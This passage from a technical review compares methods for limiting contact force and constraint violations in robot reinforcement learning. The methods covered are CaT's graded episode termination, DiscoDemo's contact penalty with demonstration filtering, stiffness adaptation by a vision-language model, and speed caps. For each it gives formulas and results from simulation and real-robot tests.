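All of these experiments ran in simulation. For the car and the wheeled robot, the evaluation cost counts the steps in violation, so a lower value means less time near obstacles, not softer collisions. A camera image can show contact but rarely how strong it is, so limiting severe impacts would require replacing the visual margin with a measured force. The critic would also need examples near the boundary, which Tayal and Nambi acknowledge are hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare.

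### Ending the episode in proportion to the violation

*CaT*, which *SoloParkour* used with square-rooted violations, does without multipliers and cost critics. Its full formula for the probability of losing all later reward is

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}}\Big)$$

Here $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, and the only change is that the learner multiplies the reward from that step onwards by $1-\delta$.

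The training signal is graded, although the formal constraint is binary. The method does not let the designer directly set how often violations are allowed, as a budget would.

The setting $p^{\max}$ determines how the penalty for a severe impact compares with the penalty for a long one. *CaT* sets it to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for foot forces above 50 N. For its other constraints, the value rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With $p^{\max}$ at 1, the earlier calculation left 36% of later reward after the press and none after the blow when the largest recent excess was 200 N. With $p^{\max}$ at 0.25, the figures would be almost equal again, at 78% and 75%.

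*CaT* compares this with two harsher versions on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. One stopped counting reward at any violation, whatever its size. The other kept the graded formula but set every $p^{\max}$ to 1. The robot learned nothing and earned no reward under either version, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Training therefore depended on both the graded formula and a low $p^{\max}$ for most constraints.

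The full method earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complex constrained method, trained on the same graded violations, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. On a real obstacle course, the *CaT* robot crossed 79% of obstacles and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The results do not include foot forces, so they don't show whether the strict setting prevented hard landings.

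### A graded penalty with a hard rule

In *DiscoDemo*, Park and colleagues combine a graded penalty during training with a pass-or-fail test afterwards. They train a policy in simulation, use it to generate demonstrations, discard the unsafe ones, and train a second policy on the rest.

The main penalty is the total force of unwanted contact, clipped at 100 N so that rare spikes do not dominate, and multiplied by 0.0001. Completing the task earns a reward of 1. This penalty is nearly useless as a guard against severe impacts, because if all three running examples were unwanted contacts, the 250 N blow would have a penalty of only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the press and 0.45 for the lean.

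Unlike the penalty, the filter limits severe impacts directly. It rejects a demonstration if the force of unwanted contact exceeds 50 N at any step or stays above 20 N for three steps (0.15 seconds). This rules out all three examples. For tasks that involve inserting a peg into a board, Park and colleagues add a squared penalty on pushing too hard and a matching filter.

The table shows results for placing a banana in a bowl and for one of the peg tasks, measured on the remaining demonstrations.

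| Training penalty | Filter | Banana: unwanted contact | Peg: unwanted contact | Peg: movement of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21.3 N·s | 73.0 N·s | 10.5 cm |
| Yes | No | 15.1 N·s | 22.9 N·s | 13.1 cm |
| No | Yes | 8.1 N·s | 3.3 N·s | 2.2 cm |
| Yes | Yes | 6.8 N·s | 1.2 N·s | 5.9 cm |

The filter reduced contact more than the penalty did, partly because it is designed to remove the episodes with the most contact. Adding the penalty let a larger share of successful episodes pass the filter. On the peg task, that share rose from 24% to 46%, so collecting 3,000 demonstrations would take about 6,500 successes instead of 12,500.

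The last column shows that penalizing one kind of harm can worsen another. With the penalty, the robot touched the surroundings less but pushed the board further, both with and without the filter. A separate limit on board movement would address that more directly than a heavier contact penalty.

Filtering works here because rejecting a demonstration wastes only computing time. On a real robot, the violation has already happened by the time a rule can reject it. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* ends a trial after three consecutive readings above 30 N, which limits how long the robot can push but not how hard the first contact is. Its graded part acts earlier. A vision-language model chooses the arm's stiffness for each phase of the task, and a force controller reduces it to as little as a fifth of that value when the measured force is too high. For an arm 1 cm from its commanded position, reducing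 the stiffness from 1,000 N/m to 200 N/m lowers the pushing force from 10 N to 2 N.

Across eight simulated contact tasks, the adaptor raised average success under the 30 N rule from 9.86% to 17.29%. Most trials still failed, so the rule was far stricter than these models could satisfy. The experiments used the rule only to score trials, not as a training cost, so they don't show how much better a policy trained on it would do.

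A rule can also act before contact. *ContactRL* scales down any commanded movement that exceeds a maximum speed. In the earlier approach-speed example, a cap of 0.5 m/s would keep the peak force at 50 N. The cap would have to be lower for a heavier arm or a stiffer object, and it would not limit the force of a slow, sustained push.
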